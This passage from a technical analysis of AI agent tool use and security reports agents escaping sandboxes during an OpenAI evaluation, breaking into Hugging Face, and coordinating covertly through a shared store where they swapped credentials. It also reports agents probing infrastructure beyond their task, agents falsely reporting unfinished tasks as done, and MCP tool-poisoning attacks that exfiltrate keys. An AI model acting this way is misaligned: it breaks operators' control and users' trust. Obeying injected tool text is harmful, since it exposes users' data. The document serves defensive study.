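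Learning by trial helped much less when every call succeeded but the tools differed in quality. Hallinan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 three chess programs of different strengths. With documentation, it always chose the best one. After learning by trial, it chose the best one 29.1% of the time, barely more than the 24.9% at the start. Results with search engines were mixed. An error message helps an agent correct the form of a call, but it often reveals little about what a successful call will do. The PocketOS agent's deletion request, for example, was valid, so there was no error in its form to correct.

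A wrong call in a benchmark wastes a little time, but an agent that tries `delete` on a live ticket queue to see how it works may lose a customer's request. Designers could train agents to avoid such trials, but this has drawbacks too. *ToolCompass* (2026) compares three training methods in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In its two case studies, an agent with no guidance on exploration wasted its budget in one and caused a failure in the other. An agent whose training suppressed exploration stopped before the final steps in both. The *ToolCompass* method, which limited trials to functions related to the task, did better than either.

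Agents can also remember what they learned, which works until the tool changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested this with six models, including one test in which the meaning of a number had changed and the documentation was incomplete. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, those with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, and those with out-of-date experience succeeded in 23%. Only 1% of the agents with out-of-date experience looked at the documentation before making their first change, compared with 35% of those with none. When they failed, they nearly always reported the task as done in their final reply. Changing interfaces are a good reason to have agents look things up each time, even when they seem to know the tool.

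### Finds that agents ignore

Discovery increases risk only if agents act on what they find, and in one set of experiments they often did not. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) put complete solutions in plain sight in three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the added solution was a command whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.54% of runs and used the command in 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the models came across a solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

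Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, meaning that the models looked for information they expected and passed over the rest. The counts alone could also mean that models sometimes left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating. Two further results fit the curiosity explanation better. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned longer, its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37%, although on AppWorld it stayed near zero. Agents were also less likely to use a solution they had found when they had a file-editing tool as well as a shell. This held in every configuration tested, and having an editor presumably wouldn't affect whether a model avoids cheating.

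The editing tool also made agents better at the tasks. A narrow tool that suits the job may therefore keep an agent working in the expected way even when it could use the shell. Designers can make use of this tendency, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. The experiments also used models from 2025, and OpenAI's research models behaved very differently a year later.

### When discovery becomes a search for a way round

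Suppose the ticket agent has answered the customer and tries `close`. It gets an error because it left out the ticket number, so it adds the number and tries again, as the command's designers would want. This time it learns from the error that closing a ticket requires a supervisor's approval. The agent could ask for approval or report that it cannot finish. It could also use `merge` to combine the ticket with one that is already closed, which would remove the ticket from the queue without approval.

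The two errors look much alike to a model, because in both cases a call has failed, a message gives the reason, and a different call might work. But the first error corrects a mistake, while the second reports a decision about who may do what. An agent that treats the second like the first has begun to look for a way around that decision, even if it uses only documented subcommands that its credential allows.

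A refusal makes it fairly clear that an agent isn't allowed to perform an operation. A missing operation is harder to interpret, because the designers may have left it out on purpose or forgotten it, or a service may be down. A resourceful employee might find another way and be thanked for it. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledges that finding hidden shortcuts can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it difficult to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts during training.

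One of its training tasks shows how this goes wrong. An agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no function for setting the time. After exploring its environment broadly, the agent found that one of its programs ran with far broader permissions than the task needed, and it used them to change the time.

The agent could not complete this task with its declared tools, but it could with the rights it actually had. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this. The grading was based on the outcome, so the model got credit for using a right that nobody had meant it to have. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely.

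### Probing during training

OpenAI searched the written reasoning its models had produced in training for similar behaviour. It found that "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing", meaning attempts to explore or exploit systems outside the task, increased over part of one training run. That run contributed to the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the incident. Probing was especially common when a task was designed to use tools or internet access that were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but with training on this scale it cannot ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

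Reward is a plausible cause of the increase, since OpenAI had seen models rewarded for this behaviour. But models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model would find more openings even if it were no more inclined to look for them. A rising curve from one run is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The measurement is also limited because it depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning and how reviewers classified it.

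Probing was also a small part of a wider problem. Cheating of all kinds rose over the training runs behind the incident, and the vast majority of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Both are ordinary reading, and an agent that reads old code to copy the answer takes the same steps as one that reads it to understand a bug.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

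The incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can develop a working attack on a software flaw. In July 2026, agents taking this test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions. They had also used a shared software store as a message board to exchange notes between runs that were supposed to be separate.

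ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If both percentages count each task once, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when the intended route failed. It does not establish that the tasks were impossible, since a stronger model might solve some of them. It also does not show that failure changed the agents' attitude to rules, because an agent with an easy task may have finished before it found the board.

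OpenAI varied how much reasoning the agents could do, in some cases allowing far more than its products do, and found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and eventually join the board. A model may grow more willing to break bounds as it runs out of legitimate ideas, but longer runs would also produce more probing if its inclination stayed constant. If an agent has a fixed probability *p* of starting to probe at each step, the probability that it starts within *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring how often agents start probing per step at different stages of a run.

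Either way, harder tasks and longer runs give an agent more chances to find and use capabilities that nobody declared. Operators may need to review permissions that seemed harmless when agents worked for five minutes if those agents now work for a day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers part of the evidence: what the agents did during the incident and why. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on it at OpenAI for a total of six days. The figures above for the training run, the unsolved tasks and reasoning effort are OpenAI's own.

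The findings also come from unusual settings. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. They were assigned to attack software, so attacking the surrounding system was closer to their task than it would be for a customer service agent. OpenAI was also looking for this behaviour after it had occurred in an earlier incident. The findings are therefore good evidence of what conditions lead agents to probe, but poor evidence of how often a commercial agent doing office work would do so.

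### The effect of the production harness

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The report describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

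A large effect is believable because Codex's production prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, and Shi and colleagues found that presentation alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Such an effect counts against the view that capable models will probe wherever they run. It also means that a test in a bare research harness may greatly overstate how much probing customers will see, and that an agent that behaves well in one harness may behave worse after a developer moves the same model to another.

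OpenAI says the tendency "can drop" this far, which suggests a favourable case rather than an average. The harness and the prompt both changed in the comparison, so it does not show which of them mattered. The drop is also given as a ratio, with no published starting rate. If half of all runs had compromised something under the simpler prompt, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 200, which is a lot for a company that runs thousands of agents a day.

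A prompt can make a model less likely to use an excessive permission, but it does not remove the permission. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher in the investigation, counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July. If a prompt had reduced that number a hundredfold, which nobody has tested, about a dozen agents would still have used the board. Agents on the board shared what they found, including working credentials.

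## Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The developer of an MCP server writes the tool list that it returns, and the harness copies this text into the model's context alongside the user's request. MCP sets no limit on a description's length or content (Shaikh and Montaruli, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). The user often never sees the text. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that some applications show descriptions on a settings page when the user adds a server, but that important details are hard to see once the agent is working.

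Whoever controls a server can write an instruction into a tool's description, and the model may follow it as if it were part of how the tool works. This is tool-description injection, a kind of prompt injection that reaches the agent when it discovers the tool.

### Influence without a call

A tool can affect the model even if the model never calls it. *Jumping the line*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, explains that the harness requests the list of tools when it connects to the server, so the descriptions are already in the context when the model first considers what to do. Approval prompts don't prevent this because they apply only to calls. A rule that denies the whole tool might keep its description out of the context, as it does in Claude Code, but a user has no reason to deny a tool that looks harmless.

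To test this, Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. It included a false statement that the operating system required extra text at the start of every command. That text would have let anyone on the machine read and write to the user's home folder. Claude Desktop and the other applications tested followed the description when they used other tools.

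MCP is supposed to keep servers apart, and the server in this test had no connection to any other. But the model read that server's text and then acted with tools from all the servers. In Miller's terms, the server had no permission to run commands but had some authority to do so through the agent.

### Poisoning, shadowing and changes after approval

Invariant Labs, another security company, disclosed the attack in the same month and named it tool poisoning. In one demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers led the agent in Cursor to read a configuration file and a key file, then pass their contents to the server in an extra parameter. The user saw what looked like a request to add two numbers. In another demonstration, the description of an unrelated tool made the agent send the user's emails to a different address.

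According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), Invariant Labs used "tool poisoning" for three attacks that later papers often separate. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name for one of them and calls the others shadowing and rug pulls. Suppose the company connects its ticket agent to an outside server that translates messages.

Poisoning, in the narrower sense, means that a malicious tool's description distorts how the model understands and uses that tool. For example, a malicious translation tool's description might lead the agent to send it a customer's whole record when it needed only one message.

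In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. The agent might start sending a copy to an outside address whenever it uses `reply`, even though nobody has changed the `ticket` command. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, stresses that the malicious server only adds text to the context, and the agent itself calls the trusted tool.

A rug pull is a change to a tool's description after someone has approved it. The translation tool's description is accurate when the company reviews it in March, but in May the server starts sending a different one.

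Poisoning and shadowing differ in which tool the agent misuses, while a rug pull is defined by its timing. The new text in May could poison the translation tool or shadow `reply`, so a rug pull can also be a poisoning or shadowing attack. Poisoning and shadowing can also overlap. The tool for adding numbers leaked data through its own parameter, but the agent had to use a separate file-reading tool to get the data.

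### The first large benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. The researchers used language models to help write 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and checked the cases by hand. Each case paired an innocent request with one malicious tool, whose description they added to the prompt next to those of the server's real tools. An attack counted as successful if the model called a real tool to carry out the harmful action, and as a failure if it called the malicious tool itself.

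Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instructions in the tool description. Wang and colleagues say models rarely refused because each harmful action was an ordinary use of a trusted tool, with nothing that safety training would obviously catch.

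Attacks that changed a parameter of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. These attacks are close to what *MCP-38* calls shadowing, and they are hard for a user to notice because the agent calls the tool the user expected.

The paper's most quoted conclusion is that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. The best evidence for this came from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a written reasoning stage. Reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four sizes tested, including from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. Size predicted vulnerability less consistently, since the second-smallest model was less vulnerable than the smallest in both modes. Results from 2026 have superseded the general claim.

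MCPTox also recorded only the calls that models produced. It did not carry them out, so its figures measure compliance and not damage.

### Seven applications compared

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues ran four attacks against seven applications for running agents with MCP. The attacks were designed to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations of attack and application safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor, and the fifth came from the coding extension Cline, which ran the remote script.

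Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions when a server registered its tools, and the other two checked them only partially. Much of the protection came from the models. Claude Desktop blocked the file-reading attack because its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to carry it out.

Huang and colleagues' design cannot really support their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used a Google model and Langflow used an older Claude model, so the application and the model often changed together. Some of the ratings also have little to do with defences. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the deceptive-link test because their text terminals could not display such a link. Cursor and Cline failed the script test by following the user's explicit instruction to download and run the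 script, not a hidden one.

### Results on 2026 models

Shaikh and Montaruli separated the two factors by running the same models through different software. Their July 2026 study covered all 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 12 configurations and 45 attack scenarios. Eleven configurations used frameworks (ready-made components for building agents), and one connected to the model directly. Each run had an honest server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, a planted secret, and a third server that recorded anything the agent sent to it.

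Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result, though the degree of harm varied. In about two-thirds of the successes, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the recording server. The secret arrived in 255 runs, less than 3% of the total. That figure probably understates the danger, because many of the calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server that were designed to send nothing on.

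The frameworks made little difference overall. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and no configuration inspected tool descriptions for instructions. But the frameworks did matter for particular models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the same nine configurations.

Differences between models were far larger. Attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro, 12.4% against GPT-5.5, 1.9% against Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, citing the suspicious description, whereas models in MCPTox almost never refused. More capable models are evidently not always more vulnerable, but they can be. Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, at 43.7% compared with 21.6%.

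Operators have reasons to be cautious about treating the Claude figures as a solution. The 45 scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar text, as Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge. An attacker can also revise a description until it works. Nasr and colleagues, cited in Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), found that attacks adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks.

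Attacks that succeed once also tend to succeed again. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran all the combinations a second time, only 635 gave a different result, so roughly 70% or more of the 2,113 successful attacks must have worked both times. An attacker who finds a description that works on a popular combination of model and framework can expect it to keep working until one of them changes. Even a model that recognises an attack may carry it out. In four of its ten failed runs, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

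The study reports a 13.9% rate for shadowing, based on a single scenario, and no separate rate for rug pulls. Comparisons between the attack classes are generally unreliable. Jamshidi and colleagues found shadowing the easiest class to block and poisoning the hardest, but shadowing-like attacks were the most successful in MCPTox. The two papers define the classes differently and measure different things, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a defence.

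### Showing descriptions to users

It seems fair to let users read any tool description that the model reads. This would expose crude attacks, like the one hidden in the tool for adding numbers. But the amount of text is a problem, since the tool definitions for the five services in Anthropic's example are as long as a short book.

Applications can instead show the user each call before it runs. Huang and colleagues report that the approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data could be out of view. People who approve calls all day also stop reading them. The researchers graded what the applications displayed but did not test how often users notice an attack, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

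Trail of Bits points out that people tend to consult assistants about things they only half understand, which a better window would not change. A developer new to a system cannot easily tell that one part of a long command is unnecessary.

### Pinned and signed descriptions

Pinning is meant to stop rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each time the harness fetches the tool list, it compares fingerprints and prompts the user again if they differ. Trail of Bits recommended a version of this in April 2025, and it adds almost no overhead. Without pinning, approval can last indefinitely. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences sit, describes applications that relaunch every approved server at startup without asking again.

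Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 12 configurations they examined compared tool descriptions between requests. They reported this and related gaps to four organisations in five reports, and the organisations rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host application protects against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain said its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies. Microsoft said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Each reply is defensible by itself, but together they leave the model as the main defence.

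A signature proves who wrote the description. The publisher signs the text with a secret key, and the harness rejects any text whose signature does not match. Jamshidi and colleagues tested this and other defences against poisoning attacks on three models. Without any added defence, the models blocked 41.2% of the attacks.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% |
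| Signed descriptions | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed rules on calls | 51.5% | 12.9% |
| Screening by a second model | 63.6% | 18.8% |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% |

Signing helped by less than six percentage points, which is unsurprising because a signature shows only that nobody has altered the text since the publisher signed it. It doesn't stop a publisher from poisoning the description before signing it, or from signing a harmful new version later with the same key.

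Pinning also misses descriptions that were already malicious when approved. It produces an alert whenever an honest developer improves the wording, and users may learn to click through these alerts. Neither method detects a change in what the tool does if its description stays the same. Detecting that requires monitoring the tool's behaviour.

### Screening by rules or a second model

The most direct defence is to check tool descriptions for instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged descriptions with suspicious patterns, encoded text or unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. In the other 25, the instruction was either outside the description or worded in a way the patterns did not cover.

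The scanner also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, or 7.2%. At that rate, it would raise about four false alarms at the start for an agent with the 58 tools in Anthropic's example. Six of the nine descriptions mentioned another tool on the same server, for instance to recommend it for a particular kind of file. Such mentions are useful, but they look much like shadowing.

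This difficulty extends beyond one scanner, because legitimate descriptions are also full of instructions. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the text accompanying 1,856 MCP tools and found that 77.21% of parameter descriptions contained operating constraints. A filter that removed every sentence phrased as an order would remove much of what the model needs to call the tools correctly.

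A second model can judge meaning as well as wording, and in the test by Jamshidi and colleagues it was the most effective single defence. It also had a high false-alarm rate, which the paper gives as 18.8% in a table and 28.2% in another set of results. Together, the three defences blocked more than a fifth of harmless requests, and in a related test they reduced the share of trials ending in an unsafe call from 36% to 15%. The screening model has to read the malicious text too, so an attacker may be able to mislead both models at once.

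The case for a second model gets weaker as the main model improves. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra with ordinary prompt injection, and only one of 43 attacks succeeded without any defence. Adding a second model as judge raised the rate of wrongly rejected calls to 11.5% without improving security, though with only one successful attack to prevent, the test could hardly have shown much benefit.

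### Separating servers

Web browsers have a same-origin policy, which generally stops a page from one site from reading another site's data. MCP has no built-in equivalent, according to *MCP-DPT*, and this makes shadowing possible.

Blocking calls to a suspicious server's tools would not have stopped any of the successful attacks in MCPTox, because the harmful calls all went to legitimate tools. To prevent shadowing, the harness has to either keep the untrusted description out of the context in which the model uses sensitive tools or remove those tools.

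Dongol proved a related result for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance and then read untrusted content such as an email. Suppose that, by the time the agent first reads such content, the harness has permanently removed every tool that an injected instruction could call. An injection can then reveal nothing through the agent's messages that the plan would not have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes only one call and that the attacker cannot learn anything from timing.

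The theorem does not cover tool poisoning, but applying the same rule to it shows why separation is hard. An agent reads tool descriptions first, so the system would have to remove the sensitive tools before the agent had used them. Dongol points out that a system that denies every call is trivially secure by this definition, so the system's usefulness needs a separate check.

A company could instead connect the translation server to a separate agent that has no other tools and receives only the message to translate. The tool description could then mislead only that agent. But the translation still has to return to the main agent and could contain an injected instruction, so this replaces injection through the description with injection through the output, which is somewhat easier to contain.

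Shaikh and Montaruli's results incidentally show a modest form of separation. The framework Pydantic AI rejects a tool if its name is already registered. This protects only against attacks that reuse a legitimate tool's name, as 14 of the 45 scenarios did. The rule is the main reason that attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded only 16.6% of the time, compared with about 24% for most frameworks.

### Whether this is only ordinary prompt injection

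Security researchers could reasonably object that instructions in tool descriptions don't need a category of their own. The mechanism is the same as with a malicious web page or a stranger's comment in a repository, and Wang and colleagues themselves call tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The success rates are not obviously different either. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on instructions planted in files, program output and similar places. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 22.9% for descriptions, though the models and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

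The objection is right about the underlying weakness, but models respond differently to instructions in the two channels. Wang and colleagues moved malicious instructions written for tool outputs into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B, these succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for instructions written for descriptions. They suggest that an instruction in an output stands out because it is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description is one of many texts that stay in context and is ignored unless something connects it to the task. The result comes from one small model and doesn't show that descriptions are the more dangerous channel, but it does mean that a good score on ordinary injection tests is little evidence of how a model will treat descriptions.

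A more important difference is that an agent has to follow tool descriptions to use the tools at all, whereas it can summarise a web page without obeying anything on it. Developers can train a model to treat web pages only as information, and can reinforce this in the harness. Nguyen and colleagues found that stricter instructions in the prompt cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of difficult cases, but somewhat reduced performance on ordinary tasks. With tool descriptions, the agent has to judge which of a server's instructions are reasonable, and a request to supply some extra context "for accuracy" may well be.

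The description is also often the agent's only source of information about what an action does. Gaver distinguished an affordance from the information about it, and whoever writes the description controls that information. They can make an action appear necessary, safe or unavailable when it isn't. In the clearest case, the Trail of Bits test, much of the harm came from a false statement about how the computer worked. A model that believed the statement would have added the harmful text while trying to do what the user wanted. Training a model to refuse orders from strangers would not fully solve this, because the model would also need an independent way to check the facts.

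A malicious description gives the agent no new permissions, but it lets the tool's author use the ones the agent already has. Limiting those permissions therefore works against this attack as it does against others. Even a translation tool that only receives and returns text lets its author give the model instructions every time the agent runs. A reviewer who considered that tool alone would approve it, because it looks like the least privileged one on the list. The company therefore has to consider everything else the agent can do before connecting the server.

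## What agent protocols declare and what they enforce

Before the company connects another server to its ticket agent, it needs to know what the server's tools do and what would stop them from doing anything else. Agent protocols help much more with the first question, because they give servers and agents a format for describing themselves. Most enforcement happens in the harness, the service that receives a call, or the system that issues credentials.

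### Schemas and behaviour hints in MCP

MCP's current version dates from 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's blog. Every tool definition must include a schema for the tool's inputs and may include one for its outputs. A strict input schema for replying to a customer might require a request number and a text, and rule out any other field. But a schema that accepts any object is also valid. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July version lets tool authors use the full vocabulary of the schema language. They can therefore write tighter conditions than before, but they don't have to.

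Servers must return results that match the output schema they declare, while the client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, is advised but not required to check them. The server is therefore mainly responsible for keeping to its own declaration. Schemas also describe only the form of a call, so a request to delete a customer's ticket fits its schema if the ticket number is a number.

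MCP has four optional hints, called annotations, that describe a tool's behaviour. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. If a hint is missing, the client is supposed to assume the worst, so it should treat a tool without annotations as one that may make destructive changes.

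The hints are hard to trust because the server's author writes them. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable", according to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers compromised by requiring clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide what to do with them. A malicious server can still label a tool read-only and have it delete files.

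Hints are more useful when the same company runs the server and the agent. The harness could then skip confirmation for `show` and ask before `delete`. The harness would enforce the rule, using the hint only to choose which rule to apply. In March, this practice was not yet common. Many servers shipped without annotations, and no client displayed them in its approval prompts.

A hint also describes only one tool at a time. The same post cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The ticket agent has all three with only `show` and `reply`, because requests contain customers' details, anyone can write a request, and replies leave the company. The company could not learn from accurate hints on both tools that the pair is risky. Several of the five proposals for new annotations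 open in March are meant to supply this kind of information.

### One request through OAuth

MCP leaves actual permissions to OAuth, a standard that lets a person allow one program to use another service without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes OAuth optional and applies it to servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's protocol. A server that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from its environment, so the protections described below don't apply to it.

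Suppose the company puts its ticket queue behind an MCP server with two scopes, `tickets:read` and `tickets:write`. A support worker, Ana, asks the agent to deal with request 4312.

1. The client calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses, names the scope that the call needs, `tickets:read`, and says where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a page in Ana's browser. Its request includes the scope and the ticket server's address.
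3. Ana logs in and agrees that the client may read tickets on her behalf.
4. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser. The client checks the sender where the reply identifies one, then exchanges the code for an access token, again giving the ticket server's address.
5. The client repeats the call with the token. The ticket server checks that the token is valid, that it covers reading and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server. Then it returns request 4312.
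6. The agent writes an answer and calls the reply tool. The server refuses again and names `tickets:write`. The client asks for both scopes, Ana consents a second time, and the client retries with the new token.

The authorization server issues a token only with the necessary consent, and the ticket server rejects calls that the token does not cover. Both servers enforce these limits regardless of how the model behaves. The client attaches the token to each call, so the model does not need to see it. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, found its token in a file.

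The check in step 5 that the token is meant for this server is called audience restriction. If Ana also grants a token for the translation server, that server's operator cannot use that token to read the ticket queue. Audience restriction does not help when a poisoned tool description leads the agent to misuse the correct token at the correct server. It would not have protected PocketOS's data either, since the agent presented the token to the company that had issued it.

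Step 6 matters for agents that discover what they can do as they work, because the refusal includes the name of the missing permission and the specification advises a client acting for a user to request it. When such an agent reaches a limit, it has a legitimate way to ask for more access, and Ana decides whether to grant it.

But the procedure only adds scopes. The new request combines the scopes the client requested earlier with the ones it now needs, so that the agent does not lose permissions while working. After the reply has gone out, the token still allows writing. If Ana next asks for a summary of another request, the agent has more permission than that task needs until the token expires, and possibly longer if the authorization server lets the client renew it. This is the same problem as in Christodorescu and colleagues' example of the browser agent that should lose its permission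 to comment.

The client's first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't specify a scope in step 1, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer decides what counts as basic. If there is no list, the client doesn't specify a scope, and the authorization server chooses.

Another option in MCP works against step 6. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools lets a server list only the tools that the token's scopes permit. With a read-only token, Ana's agent would not see the reply tool, so it would never call it and never receive the refusal that leads to a request for more scope. Hiding tools this way shortens the tool list and reduces unplanned discovery, but the agent may report that it cannot reply when it only needed to ask for more scope.

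### What a scope leaves out

A scope is a short string. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical one, `files.read`, does not specify which documents are relevant, what the task is for, who may receive the contents, how many times the agent may read, or when the work is done and the permission should end.

The ticket queue's server could offer the twelve subcommands of the earlier `ticket` command as operations. Three of them (`show`, `search` and `export`) only read, and the other nine make changes or send something. In this example, the queue holds 1,000 requests.

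| What the token covers | Operations | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| `tickets` | 12 | 1,000 |
| `tickets:read` and `tickets:write` | 12 | 1,000 |
| `tickets:show` and `tickets:reply` | 2 | 1,000 |
| `tickets:show` and `tickets:reply`, for request 4312 only | 2 | 1 |

Dividing the service into read and write scopes helps restrict an agent that only reads. Ana's agent has to read and reply, so it gets both scopes and all twelve operations, including `delete`. Giving each operation its own scope would limit the agent to two operations, but it could still reply to any customer in the queue.

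Even the permission in the last row doesn't specify a purpose. An agent with that permission could promise the customer a refund the company never approved, or reveal the contents of an internal note, and no service could detect this from the token. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place checks. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and little about why the agent is calling.

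OAuth can express the last row through an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, which replaces the string with a structured object that lists actions, locations and types of data. MCP also allows a server to work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call, so the ticket server could require a special scope for requests marked confidential. Both depend on somebody defining these distinctions and writing the code to check them, and PocketOS's hosting company had not distinguished between operations at all.

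Without such checks, an agent that passes a request number is in the same position as Miller's program `cp`. MCP's advice covers this problem for handles, the identifiers that a server gives out for things like shopping baskets. If the server authenticates its callers, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. Anyone who has the handle can use what it refers to if the server doesn't authenticate callers.

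### Agent cards in A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers requests from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. Version 1.0.1 followed in May.

An A2A agent publishes a card, a structured file that gives its name, address, provider, login requirements and skills. A card might advertise a skill for planning delivery routes, with a description, some example requests and the scopes that a caller needs. (These skills are unrelated to the skill files that agents load.) The A2A specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". They describe behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed, and do not limit what else it can do. A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their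 tools, so the card may show only a route planner when the agent also has a shell and a database password. The card therefore does not show what Miller calls the agent's authority.

The provider may sign the card but, as with tool descriptions, a valid signature does not make the contents accurate.

The agent that receives a request is responsible for enforcement. It must authenticate every caller, but the specification lets each implementation decide what a caller may do. Guidance that A2A published in 2025 suggests that a caller's scopes could grant access to some skills and not others. But requests don't name the skill, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the receiving agent has to infer it from the text of the message. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in publicizing this gap, but the message format in the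 specification confirms it.

An MCP call includes the tool's name, which a simple program can compare with a list. However, a person or program has to interpret a message such as "Restart the payment service and tell me what went wrong" to determine which permission applies. If a language model interprets the message, the access check depends on the same kind of judgement that prompt injection corrupts. An operator can avoid this problem by giving each sensitive skill a separate agent and address, but this requires running more agents.

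AGNTCY suggests that callers name the operation in a field reserved for extensions, though nobody has registered such an extension. The receiving agent would use the name only to limit what the caller can do, so a caller who declares a restart could not get a deletion. The agent must not treat the name as proof of permission, or callers could give themselves rights by declaring them.

A2A has better support for requesting permission during a task. An agent that reaches a step it isn't allowed to take can pause the task and report that it needs authorization. If the caller is also an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task too, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person. For example, an on-call engineer who asked for a slow checkout page to be fixed might get a request to let an agent three steps down the chain restart the payment service.

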